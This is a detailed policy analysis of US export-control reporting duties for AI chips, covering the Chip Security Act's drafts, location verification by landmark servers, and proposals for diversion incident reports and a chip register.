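Hoefer also warns that a tracking system would attract hackers and could reveal sensitive sites. How serious these risks are depends on what the system collects. The exchange with a landmark reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but not the data the chip is processing. IAPS adds that no one can use the method to monitor a chip unilaterally, because it lets owners make location claims that others can check. A central register with the intended address of every chip would be a much more attractive target than the timing results.

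Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own tool, collects far more data than a landmark would. Its readings of how hard thousands of chips are working go to a service run by an American supplier and could show when a company is training a new model. A foreign neocloud that worries about privacy therefore has more reason to object to Fleet Intelligence than to a simple timed reply. Nvidia has made the agent's code open source, so customers can inspect what it sends, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

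Another fear is that location checks will lead to remote control. In December 2025 Nvidia said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches (hidden ways for an outsider to disable them) or backdoors (hidden ways to enter them). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill requires none of these and specifically excludes kill switches. That answers the objection to the bill as written, but foreign customers could reasonably see location checks as a first step towards stricter controls. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip would stop working or slow down if nobody could verify its location. Foster earlier told Reuters that he wanted unlicensed chips not to start up at all, and he now plans a stricter bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

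The trade associations' main commercial worry is that such fears will reduce American companies' sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good business reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make it look as if Washington controls American technology. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and customers who share their doubts could turn to Huawei, though its chips are still fewer and less capable than Nvidia's.

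Six other companies, however, expect verification to bring faster export approvals and larger sales, and wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Their argument is stronger now than before November, because ordinary buyers in Malaysia and four other countries need licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest, fully vetted customers there faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped those customers get their chips. BIS has not said that such a promise would help.

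## What companies must report now and under the Chip Security Act

When inspections, timed replies or shipping records give a company reason to think that its chips have gone to China, US law mostly lets the company decide whether to tell the government. Chip sellers give the government a good deal of information about each sale, but as of December 2026 they have no general duty to report that a customer appears to have diverted chips. The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill before Congress, could change this. The 2025 versions would have required such reports, while an amendment from June 2026 would let the Commerce Department decide whether to require them.

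### Reports and records that the rules already require

| Duty | Who | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export filing | The US exporter or its agent | Recipient, destination, classification, value and any licence number | Before departure (at least two hours before, for air freight) | The Automated Export System, which Customs and the Census Bureau use |
| Record-keeping | Companies and people under US jurisdiction who take part in the transaction | Contracts, invoices, shipping papers and correspondence | Kept for five years | BIS, if it asks |
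| Licence conditions | The licence holder, and others the licence names | Whatever the licence specifies | As the licence specifies | BIS |
| Fabricator reports | Makers of advanced chips, such as TSMC | Sales to certain chip designers, with information about those customers | Quarterly | BIS |
| Data-centre reports | Data centres that BIS has approved as validated end users | The chips they hold, based on an inventory log | Twice a year | BIS |

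The export filing is usually the government's first record of a shipment. It names the recipient but does not list serial numbers, so an official can see that 200 servers left for Malaysia but not which ones. It also covers only exports from the United States. If a server builder ships from its own facility in Taiwan to Johor, it makes no US filing for that shipment, and nobody makes one when the buyer ships the servers onward.

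Companies must keep their records for five years from the end of the transaction, which can be the export itself or a later re-export or diversion that the company knows about. BIS sees these records only if it asks for them, so they help investigators who already have a suspect but do little to help BIS find one.

Licence conditions are more flexible because BIS can write them for a particular buyer. For example, it could license the invented Johor order on condition that the seller report every three months which servers are still running there. A sale that needs no licence has no such conditions. However, sellers who use the November 2026 exemption for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries must still report the transaction.

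The quarterly reports required by section 743.9 of the EAR concern a different kind of front company, a chip designer that orders new chips from a factory on behalf of a blacklisted firm. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo in 2024 after a chip made for Sophgo apparently turned up in a Huawei processor. BIS learns from the reports who is ordering advanced chips from the factories, but not what happens to an Nvidia server after a reseller sells it.

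BIS regularly learns what a site holds months after delivery only from the data-centre reports. These reports cover few of the sites that matter, because only data centres with validated status file them, and an operator that plans to send its servers to China can choose not to apply.

### Whether a seller must report suspected diversion

A company that learns of an export violation involving its products usually does not have to report it to BIS. The EAR do forbid the company to sell, finance, transport or service a controlled product if it knows that a violation involving that product has occurred or is about to occur. A server builder that learns its machines are in Shenzhen must therefore stop sending spare parts and firmware updates, but it generally does not have to tell BIS why it stopped.

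A seller who cannot resolve a red flag before a sale can also drop the order without telling BIS. The buyer can then place the same order with a competitor that doesn't know about the problem. When Super Micro blocked Megaspeed, for example, the EAR did not generally require it to tell BIS or Nvidia. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed about four months later.

Companies that have made statements to the government are an exception. Under section 764.2(g) of the EAR, a company's statements to BIS remain in effect. If the company later receives information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed, it must notify BIS in writing immediately. Suppose the seller in the Johor case stated in its licence application that all 200 servers would stay in Johor, and later learned that 80 had left. It would have good reason to think it must tell BIS.

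This duty would not have applied to the same seller before November, because the seller would have needed no licence and so would have made no such statement in an application. The regulation also does not specify how long the duty lasts after delivery, so a company could argue that it described the sale accurately at the time and never promised to report what its customer did afterwards. BIS could settle this by writing a clear reporting condition into each licence.

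Other parts of US law require companies to report on people they deal with, as banks must with suspicious transactions. The EAR also require American companies to report requests to join certain foreign boycotts, even if they refuse. A seller may therefore have to tell BIS if it is asked to certify that its servers contain no Israeli parts, even though it may not have to report hearing that its servers have been repacked for shipment to Shenzhen.

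### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company that thinks it has broken the rules can report itself to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. For a serious violation, it sends a short notice as soon as it can, then investigates and submits a full account within 180 days. Minor or technical violations need only a brief description. The company gets credit only if it reports before the government has learned of the matter from someone else and begun an investigation.

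BIS's penalty guidelines reward disclosure by halving the starting point for a civil fine. For a serious export violation involving AI servers, the legal maximum is normally twice the value of the transaction. If the seller of the $70 million Johor order had broken the rules in a single transaction, the starting points would be:

| | The seller disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
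| Ordinary case | Up to $35 million | Up to $70 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $70 million | Up to $140 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for the circumstances. Since April 2023 it has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor, and it wrote this policy into the guidelines in September 2024. A company that chooses not to disclose therefore loses the reduction and may also face a higher fine, although failing to disclose is still not a separate offence. The Justice Department handles criminal cases separately, so a company that wants credit from prosecutors has to disclose to the department as well as to BIS.

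These incentives are weaker when detection is unlikely. A company that expects the top figure in an ordinary case would pay $35 million if it discloses, or $70 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds 50%, and Epoch AI's guess for chip smuggling is about 25%. The aggravating factor lowers the break-even point somewhat. More importantly, BIS has historically closed most disclosures with a warning letter or no action. A company with a minor problem can therefore expect to pay far less than the table's figures, but one with a large and deliberate violation cannot count on such leniency.

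Self-disclosure also does little for an honest seller deceived by a front company. If the seller did not know about the diversion, it may have no violation to disclose. It can still send BIS a tip about the customer, and BIS says it will count a useful tip in the seller's favour if the seller later faces enforcement action. That is a small reward for a report that may end a profitable relationship and prompt officials to ask what the seller knew.

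### The 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Republicans Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood and Democrats Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer among the House cosponsors.

The May bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on AI chips before export. The Senate text on GovInfo defined a chip security mechanism broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The House text on congress.wiki also told Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year, including ones that would "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use. A mechanism that hinders use does much more than locate a chip, so foreign customers had some reason to worry about remote control.

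The bill also contained a duty to report diversion. A tracked-changes draft from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), kept that duty but extended the deadline for introducing it from 180 days to a year. In August Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Under it, Commerce would have had to make licence holders "promptly report" credible information that a chip:

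- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- had gone to a different user;
- had suffered tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to fool its security mechanism.

"Credible information" could come from any source. If a warehouse worker had sent the seller photographs of its servers in unmarked boxes, the seller would probably have had to file a report, whether or not a location check had failed. The second condition also covered chips that never crossed a border. If a Malaysian reseller had handed its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same building, the user would have changed, and the seller would have had to report the change once it had credible information about it.

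But the duty applied only to companies that had received "a license, or other authorization", and most ordinary sales to Southeast Asia did not need one at the time. Super Micro might therefore have had no duty to report Company-1 even under this version. The November 2026 rule has since closed much of that gap.

The August text was a discussion draft, and some parts were unfinished. After a provision letting Commerce keep a record of exported chips, a drafter had written, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

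### The June 2026 amendment

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026. Huizenga then offered a further revision as an amendment to the next defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The amendment calls for a study before the requirement, roughly as the trade associations had asked.

Commerce would start by identifying possible mechanisms, estimating their costs and consulting industry, security and privacy specialists, and researchers. The remaining steps have deadlines, and the last column shows when they would fall if the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

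| Step | Deadline | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exported chips | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
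| Requirement for improved mechanisms, if Commerce wants one | Two years after that review | End of 2030 |

If Commerce published the proposed rule on its deadline, it would have only 95 days to collect comments, answer them and issue the final rule on time. It could allow more time by publishing the proposal earlier. Agencies often miss deadlines of this kind, and the amendment sets no penalty for missing one.

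The requirement covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would therefore not apply to chips already abroad until they changed hands or crossed a border. An owner who lawfully bought H200s in 2025 and keeps them would not have to install anything.

### Which mechanisms would count

The June amendment gives three examples of acceptable mechanisms and lets Commerce add others:

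- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.

Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, would have to show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

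Commerce could accept the signed statements only if it determined that the American company or its subsidiary verifiably certifies that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could probably meet this condition for its own data centres in Malaysia without measuring any chip's location. A Malaysian neocloud would more likely face audits or landmark servers, since the amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company.

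Commerce's choice would greatly affect what companies find out. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, an audit that only compared labels could have passed the replicas, while landmark servers would have received no valid replies from the replicas.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who reports having no legal experience, makes a related criticism in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise audits, so a buyer with enough warning can prepare the site. This is a fair reading of the text. Commerce could still fix the problem by requiring short notice in the final rule, because nothing in the amendment prevents that.

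### A record of chips and users

The amendment would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of covered chips, including the location and current end user of each, and to verify a chip's owner and location abroad by any method it considers appropriate.

To compile the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, exporting, guarding or overseeing the chips. The August 2025 draft had limited these demands to licence holders. The longer list could include Nvidia, a server builder, a distributor such as TD Synnex and the firm that guards a warehouse, so Commerce could follow a chip through several sales if each company cooperated. It is unclear whether Commerce could make a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur answer.

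This power could matter more than the clause on reporting diversion. If Commerce required every seller to update the record after a resale, a company that could not say where 80 servers had gone would have to leave a gap or lie. BIS could investigate the gap without waiting for anyone to accuse a customer of smuggling. It would need staff and software, which the amendment itself does not fund.

### The waiver and the exclusions

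Commerce could waive any of the requirements only if it determined that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to show that its other export-control powers had not dealt with the problem of large numbers of foreign chips not covered by the Act. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven in the August 2025 draft, and a detailed quantitative analysis, but the Act would not give Congress a veto.

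Commerce might not need the waiver. The March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the text Rehman quotes. The June amendment requires them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. If Commerce disliked the policy, it could recommend a weak mechanism, such as a yearly signed statement, and then require only that.

The amendment also lists things that the Act does not direct Commerce to do:

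- require a kill switch, geofencing (limiting a chip to a set area) or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions;
- require location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware;
- apply the requirements to chips inside the United States;
- apply the mechanism requirements to a company that only manufactures the chips, such as TSMC;
- cover chips that companies do not design or market for AI data centres.

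The Act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. It also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The Act therefore gives foreign customers no guarantee against a kill switch.

The Chip Security Act would not cover chips inside the United States, which leaves a gap for smugglers who buy them there. In Operation Gatekeeper, the hardware was in American warehouses before workers allegedly relabelled it for export. A seller would have no duty under the Act to secure chips for a domestic customer, and a smuggler who then exported them would be unlikely to add a tracking mechanism. The gap would be small if Nvidia put the same firmware on every chip, which may be cheaper than making separate versions. But tracking would still work only if the owner left the firmware running and connected.

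### From "must report" to "may include"

Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The August 2025 draft uses a different verb here and also differs from the amendment in other ways.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Commerce must impose one | Commerce may impose one |
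| Who would report | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Left to the rule |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a changed user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to rule out diversion to a destination of concern, including cases with evidence of tampering |
| When | Promptly | After a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |
| What the mechanism has to establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
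| Later improvements to mechanisms | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |

The optional wording gives BIS little power that it lacks today. BIS created the quarterly fabricator reports by regulation, without an order from Congress, and could probably require diversion reports the same way, but it has not done so since the chip controls began in 2022. The 2025 wording was valuable because it left BIS no choice. Under the June wording, a company that objects to reporting can lobby Commerce during the rulemaking, and a later administration can drop the requirement without asking Congress.

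The reporting trigger in the June wording is narrower than the 2025 draft's in one respect and much wider in another. Suppose a former employee tells the server builder that the Johor reseller has given 80 servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The 2025 draft would have required a licence holder to report this if it found the employee credible. A duty limited to the June wording would not apply, because the servers never reached a destination of concern and would still pass the location check. The same wording might require the seller to report a thousand chips that a careless but honest customer had disconnected from the network.

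A good argument for a trigger based on failed checks is that a company cannot avoid reporting by deciding that a tip is not "credible", and BIS can compare the reports with the landmark operator's results. The grace period for repairs would also prevent many false alarms. But a smuggler could use that period to move or resell the hardware, and the risk depends heavily on whether Commerce allows three days or three months.

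The June wording could also cover more companies, because it does not limit the duty to licence holders. Commerce would have to ask the public which companies the duty should cover. It would also have to consult on how companies should submit these notifications, even though the amendment lets it choose not to require any.

On balance the change weakens the bill, because the 2025 draft guaranteed at least some reports and the June wording does not. A good final rule under the June wording could still cover the landmark operator and unlicensed sales, and so produce better reports than the 2025 draft would have.

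Any requirement Commerce set would be enforceable, because the amendment treats a violation of the Act, or of a rule under it, as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. A company that hid a failed check that a rule required it to report could therefore face the same penalties as one that broke other export controls.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters argue that BIS cannot enforce controls on chips it cannot track, and that verification could also help honest exporters. The August 2025 draft says the mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with faster and larger shipments to partner countries. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend such changes but does not require it to make them. The companies that wrote to Congress supporting the bill will therefore get its main commercial benefit only if Commerce chooses to make those changes.

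The June amendment partly addresses the objections of the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups by requiring a study, a cost analysis and the use of techniques that are already feasible. It does not give them what they most wanted, because the one-year deadline applies even if the study finds serious problems, unless Commerce narrows its recommendations or uses the waiver.

Others think the bill has become too weak. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines and urges Commerce to finish well before them. Speed matters because Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 280,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers kept up that pace, the change from 180 days to a year would let roughly another 140,000 through before the rule took effect. An earlier rule would have stopped fewer than that, since no mechanism would catch all of them. It would also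 have been hard to study, propose and finish a workable rule in 180 days.

### The defence bill and the Act's status

The Act has survived several disputes that had little to do with chips. By mid-July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three chip bills with bipartisan support, and senators planned to add them to their own defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). That week Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war in Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

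The chip bills then needed the agreement of Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so just before he led the hearing with Jensen Huang. The Business Times reports that his approval allowed lawmakers to put the bills in the final package, and that criticism of Huang and Nvidia from both parties helped build support.

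The House released the text of the combined defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in the article, said the legislation would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. If so, BIS could attach reporting conditions to those licences too.

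Neither news report says whether the final text makes diversion reports mandatory. Lawmakers have changed the Act repeatedly, so the June amendment is only a guide to what the December bill requires. A company preparing for the new law should check these clauses in the December text first:

| Clause | June 2026 wording | What a change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion reports | The final rule "may include" them | "Shall include" would make some reporting certain |
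| Trigger | Failure to rule out diversion to a destination of concern | Adding a changed user would cover hand-overs within Malaysia |
| Strength of the mechanism | As far as Commerce's recommendations go | "Maximum extent practicable" would leave Commerce less room to choose a weak one |
| Record of chips and users | Commerce may keep one | A required record would expose missing chips even without diversion reports |
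| Waiver | Several findings and 30 days' notice | Fewer findings would make the whole Act easier to suspend |

As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, after which the Senate would have to pass it and the president sign it. If the final text follows the June amendment, companies would have no new duty to report diversion until Commerce issues its rule. In the meantime, the existing filings, licence conditions and voluntary disclosures would continue to apply.

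## Designing a duty to report diversion and the efforts against it

If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department may have to decide whether companies must report diversion and what a report should contain. It could ask for both incident reports and periodic compliance reports. An incident report would describe apparent diversion involving a particular chip, customer or shipment, giving investigators a lead. A periodic report would describe what a company does to prevent and detect diversion, and the results. This would help investigators understand why a company has filed no incident reports, since its customers may be honest or it may have stopped looking for diversion.

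### What an incident report should contain

An investigator should be able to start work from the report without calling the company back. In the invented Johor case, where 80 of 200 servers never reached the data centre, the seller would give:

- the serial numbers of the 80 servers and their 640 chips, with the date of the last valid check on each;
- the reseller and its owners, the stated end user, the freight company, whoever paid and whoever introduced the order;
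- the delivery addresses on the invoice, the waybill and the end-user statement;
- what raised the suspicion and what the seller has done to test it;
- any orders from the same buyer that have not yet shipped.

The person who introduced the order needs a separate field, because a blocked broker can return with a different front company.

American banks normally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. That is too slow for servers, which can reach Shenzhen the same day. European data protection law is a better model because it gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. A chip seller could send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. If the servers were still in transit, the seller would need to call BIS the same day, while customs officers could still stop them.

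### What a periodic report should contain

Five figures would show most of what a company does. Each is easy to manipulate, so the form has to define it closely.

| Item | What the company would state | How it could flatter the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers refused | Number and value of orders refused, by reason, with names in a confidential annex | Count refusals over incomplete forms |
| Sites checked | Sites and chips checked, the method, and who chose the sample | Visit easy sites, or read labels without testing chips |
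| Chips unaccounted for | Chips missing at the start, newly missing, found, confirmed as diverted, and still missing | Record missing chips as scrapped |
| Time to resolve alarms | The median time, the slowest tenth, and alarms open for more than 30 days | Close alarms without investigating |
| Staff employed | Full-time compliance staff, orders per person, and whether staff can stop a sale | Count salespeople who have other duties |

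The number of refusals is hard to interpret alone, because a high figure could mean that a company screens well or that it attracts smugglers. The number of chips unaccounted for comes closest to measuring results, and the figures have to add up from one report to the next. Suppose a company starts the half-year with 400 chips unaccounted for and loses track of 2,000 more. If it finds 1,850 and confirms that smugglers diverted 50, it must report 500 still unaccounted for and start the next report from that number. On this form, Nvidia would have to report how many of Megaspeed's chips it found.

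Reporting twice a year seems reasonable, since Avellar and Grunewald note that validated data centres already report that often. BIS should probably publish only industry totals, because smugglers could use figures for each company to find the sellers that refuse the fewest orders.

### What bank reporting has produced

Suspicious activity reports are the obvious precedent. Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators cannot follow up on each one and seem to use the reports mainly as an archive. They and other authorised users searched FinCEN's collection almost 64 million times in fiscal 2025.

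FinCEN held at least one filing about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. The 88.6% figure also includes routine filings, such as the reports banks must make on cash transactions above $10,000, so it overstates how often a bank had noticed something wrong. At the FBI, 39% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a suspicious activity or cash report, as were 15% of those into international terrorism.

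These figures come from agencies that run or use the system, and they do not show how many reports described real crimes or how many cases would have failed without a report. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, but FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

Chip reports could be useful in the same way. BIS might do nothing with a report on the Kuala Lumpur reseller for a year, then find it when the same broker or warehouse address appeared in another case. To make this possible, the reports would need searchable fields for names, addresses and serial numbers. Chip reports could also be more precise than bank reports, because a seller can state that a specific chip has not responded to a signed test since a given date, while a bank usually has only a pattern of payments that looks odd.

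### Why heavy fines can produce useless reports

The economist Előd Takáts developed the best-known criticism of bank reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). He modelled a bank that monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal about whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only the report, not everything the bank knows. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports every transaction, so its reports don't help the government tell which ones are likely to be laundering.

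A simplified version of this trade-off shows how a chip seller might behave. Let q be the chance that a customer is a smuggler, d the chance that the government would find out, F the fine for not reporting and c the cost of a report. The seller saves money by reporting whenever:

**q × d × F > c**

Suppose a report costs $2,000 in staff time and the government would discover a quarter of diversions.

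| Fine for not reporting | The seller reports any customer whose chance of being a smuggler exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8% |
| $1 million | 0.8% |
| $10 million | 0.08% |
| $140 million, the maximum for an export violation on the Johor order | 0.006% |

If 1% of customers were smugglers, a $1 million fine would be enough to make the seller report customers who looked no more suspicious than average.

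Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing unhelpful ones. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those more on its own and banks already have more reason to report them. As evidence, he notes that American fines had risen over the previous ten years, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001. Banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell while estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits his model, though prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001.

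Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute Takáts, since an inspection differs from a larger fine, but it suggests that BIS could visit companies to get more reports without making the reports worthless.

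The model fits chip sellers only partly, because it assumes that nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew. A landmark server leaves a record, so BIS could prove that a chip had not responded for a month and that its seller had not reported it. It is therefore safer to penalize sellers firmly for failing to report a recorded event than for misjudging a customer. Takáts also assumes that banks report honestly. If a seller's managers are helping the smugglers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, a low fine would only give them less reason to report.

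### How many alarms would be real

Honest companies can also send too many reports because most chips are where they should be. Suppose a location system covers 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 10,000. If the system flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 9,500 diverted chips and 19,800 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

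- True alarms: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- False alarms: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800
- Share that are real: 9,500 ÷ 29,300 = 32%

Only about a third of the alarms involve diverted chips. For every diverted chip there are 99 that have not been diverted, so even a small error rate among those 99 produces many false alarms.

Now suppose the seller makes a second check before filing an incident report, for instance by asking the owner to run a signed test during a video call. If this check confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones, 8,550 true and 1,980 false alarms remain, so 81% of the remaining alarms are real. The check also wrongly clears 950 diverted chips, on top of the 500 that never raised an alarm.

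| Share of chips diverted | Real alarms after the first check | Real alarms after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 32% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 30% |

These results depend on the two checks failing for different reasons. Chips kept offline in a secure laboratory cannot answer a landmark server, and the laboratory may not allow a video call either. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, 46% of the remaining alarms would be real. If the auditor on the video call accepted a label instead of a signed reply, a smuggler with good replicas could also get more true alarms cleared.

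The number of cases matters as much as the percentage. If alarms always affected whole eight-chip servers, the first check would flag about 3,660 servers for every million chips, and about 1,320 would remain flagged after the second. The first figure is about twice the number of post-shipment checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. Many of the flagged servers would share a building, which would reduce the number of visits needed, but several million chips are already in use, so the total number of flagged servers would be higher.

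### Who reports, and what triggers a report

The CAIS Action Fund describes an arrangement in which companies hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they obtain credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This keeps most of the data away from the government. But each company then decides what counts as credible, and it may lose a good customer if it reports.

A fixed trigger makes it harder for a company to ignore signs of diversion. A rule could require a report whenever a chip has given no valid reply for 14 days and the owner has not registered it as stored or under repair. Banks must report large cash transactions automatically and suspicious ones on their own judgement, and each duty covers a weakness of the other. Money launderers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, but bank staff can sometimes recognise the pattern. Chip smugglers could likewise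 register stolen servers as "in storage", but a warehouse worker might know that the servers are not there.

The judgement-based trigger should cover a change of user within the same country, as the August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act did, because a location check would miss such a change.

Often a company other than the seller discovers a problem with the hardware. A freight company may see workers move servers into unmarked boxes, and a data-centre operator may notice that a delivery is short. Each company that handles the chips should therefore report what it learns first-hand, but should not have to investigate everyone else. Several companies could file a joint report on the same event, which would save work and give BIS a single, fuller account.

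### A chip register and one responsible body

These triggers work only if somebody knows where each chip should be. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, verifying that the chip is there and reporting when it isn't, even after several resales. CSET argues that a chain of resellers gives too many companies a chance not to comply. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could simply fail to report its own missing servers. A central body would notice that the chips had stopped responding, no matter who owned them.

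CSET suggests three candidates. BIS has legal powers and no sales to protect, but it has few staff and old technology. Chip designers know the hardware best, and Nvidia already runs a monitoring service, but they would have to report their own customers, and each would cover only its own chips. A certified third party could cover every brand without that conflict of interest. CSET already prefers such a body to run the landmark servers, and it seems the best choice for the register too. BIS would need to pay it or assign its fees so that it does not depend on any one seller.

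A register would list each chip's serial number and public key (which anyone can use to check the chip's signature), its site, owner, end user and licence, and the date of its last valid check. It would work much like a vehicle register. When a reseller sold a server, both sides would confirm the sale, and the seller would remain responsible until the buyer confirmed it. Inspectors could draw random samples from the register, which would also show when one data centre's orders from different sellers together needed more power than the site has.

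The operator of a chip registry would know only what companies declared. A front company can register a false end user as easily as it can sign a false statement, although a false address would be exposed once landmark servers stopped receiving fast replies from the chips. Older chips are a larger gap because many have already changed owners abroad without any record. Manufacturers could require registration before they repaired a chip or updated its firmware, which would gradually bring in honest owners. The registry would also attract spies, so its operator should keep customers' names separate from the location data and record every search.

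Giving one body the duty to report diversion should not relieve everyone else of it. The operator can tell that a chip has stopped responding, but a seller may have evidence the operator lacks, such as photographs of servers in unmarked boxes. If the law required only the operator to report, the seller would not have to report that evidence.

### Sharing warnings between sellers

Under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, registered financial institutions can warn one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being liable to the customer. The law firm Sidley describes updated guidance that extends this protection to suspected fraud and encourages institutions to file joint reports.

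| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions registered to share | More than 6,100 | More than 7,200 |
| Institutions that mentioned sharing in a report | 1,693 | About 1,690 |
| Suspicious activity reports that mentioned sharing | 48,223 | About 65,480 |

The earlier column comes from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Reports that mentioned sharing rose by 36% in a year, but the number of institutions filing them hardly changed. Fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned sharing in a report in fiscal 2025, and those reports made up only 1.4% of the total. Some institutions may share without saying so, but registering evidently does not lead most of them to share actively. A voluntary scheme for chip sellers might also depend on a few large companies.

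Even that could help, because a few companies sell most AI servers. If Super Micro had been able to warn Nvidia safely when it blocked Megaspeed, Nvidia might have reviewed the account sooner. Competing sellers could share facts such as a false address or a refused inspection, but each would have to decide for itself whether to sell, since an agreement to boycott a customer could break competition law. Only compliance staff should see the warnings, because a sales manager working with smugglers could otherwise learn which front company had been exposed.

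Every seller might also turn away an honest Malaysian cloud company without explaining why. BIS should let a refused customer submit documents for review, and sellers should delete a warning if the review clears the customer.

### Confidentiality and protection for honest reporters

A seller should not tell a customer that it has filed a report, but stopping a delivery may reveal that it has. BIS should reply quickly when a shipment is waiting. It could tell the seller to cancel, or authorise a monitored delivery if investigators want to see who collects the goods. The seller cannot safely make that choice alone, because it is illegal to ship goods knowing that a violation is about to occur.

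Companies will also worry about trade secrets. The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would apply the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act to information collected under the Chip Security Act. That would help, but the provision does not stop a customer from suing over a mistaken report. Banks are legally protected from such suits, and chip companies would need the same protection.

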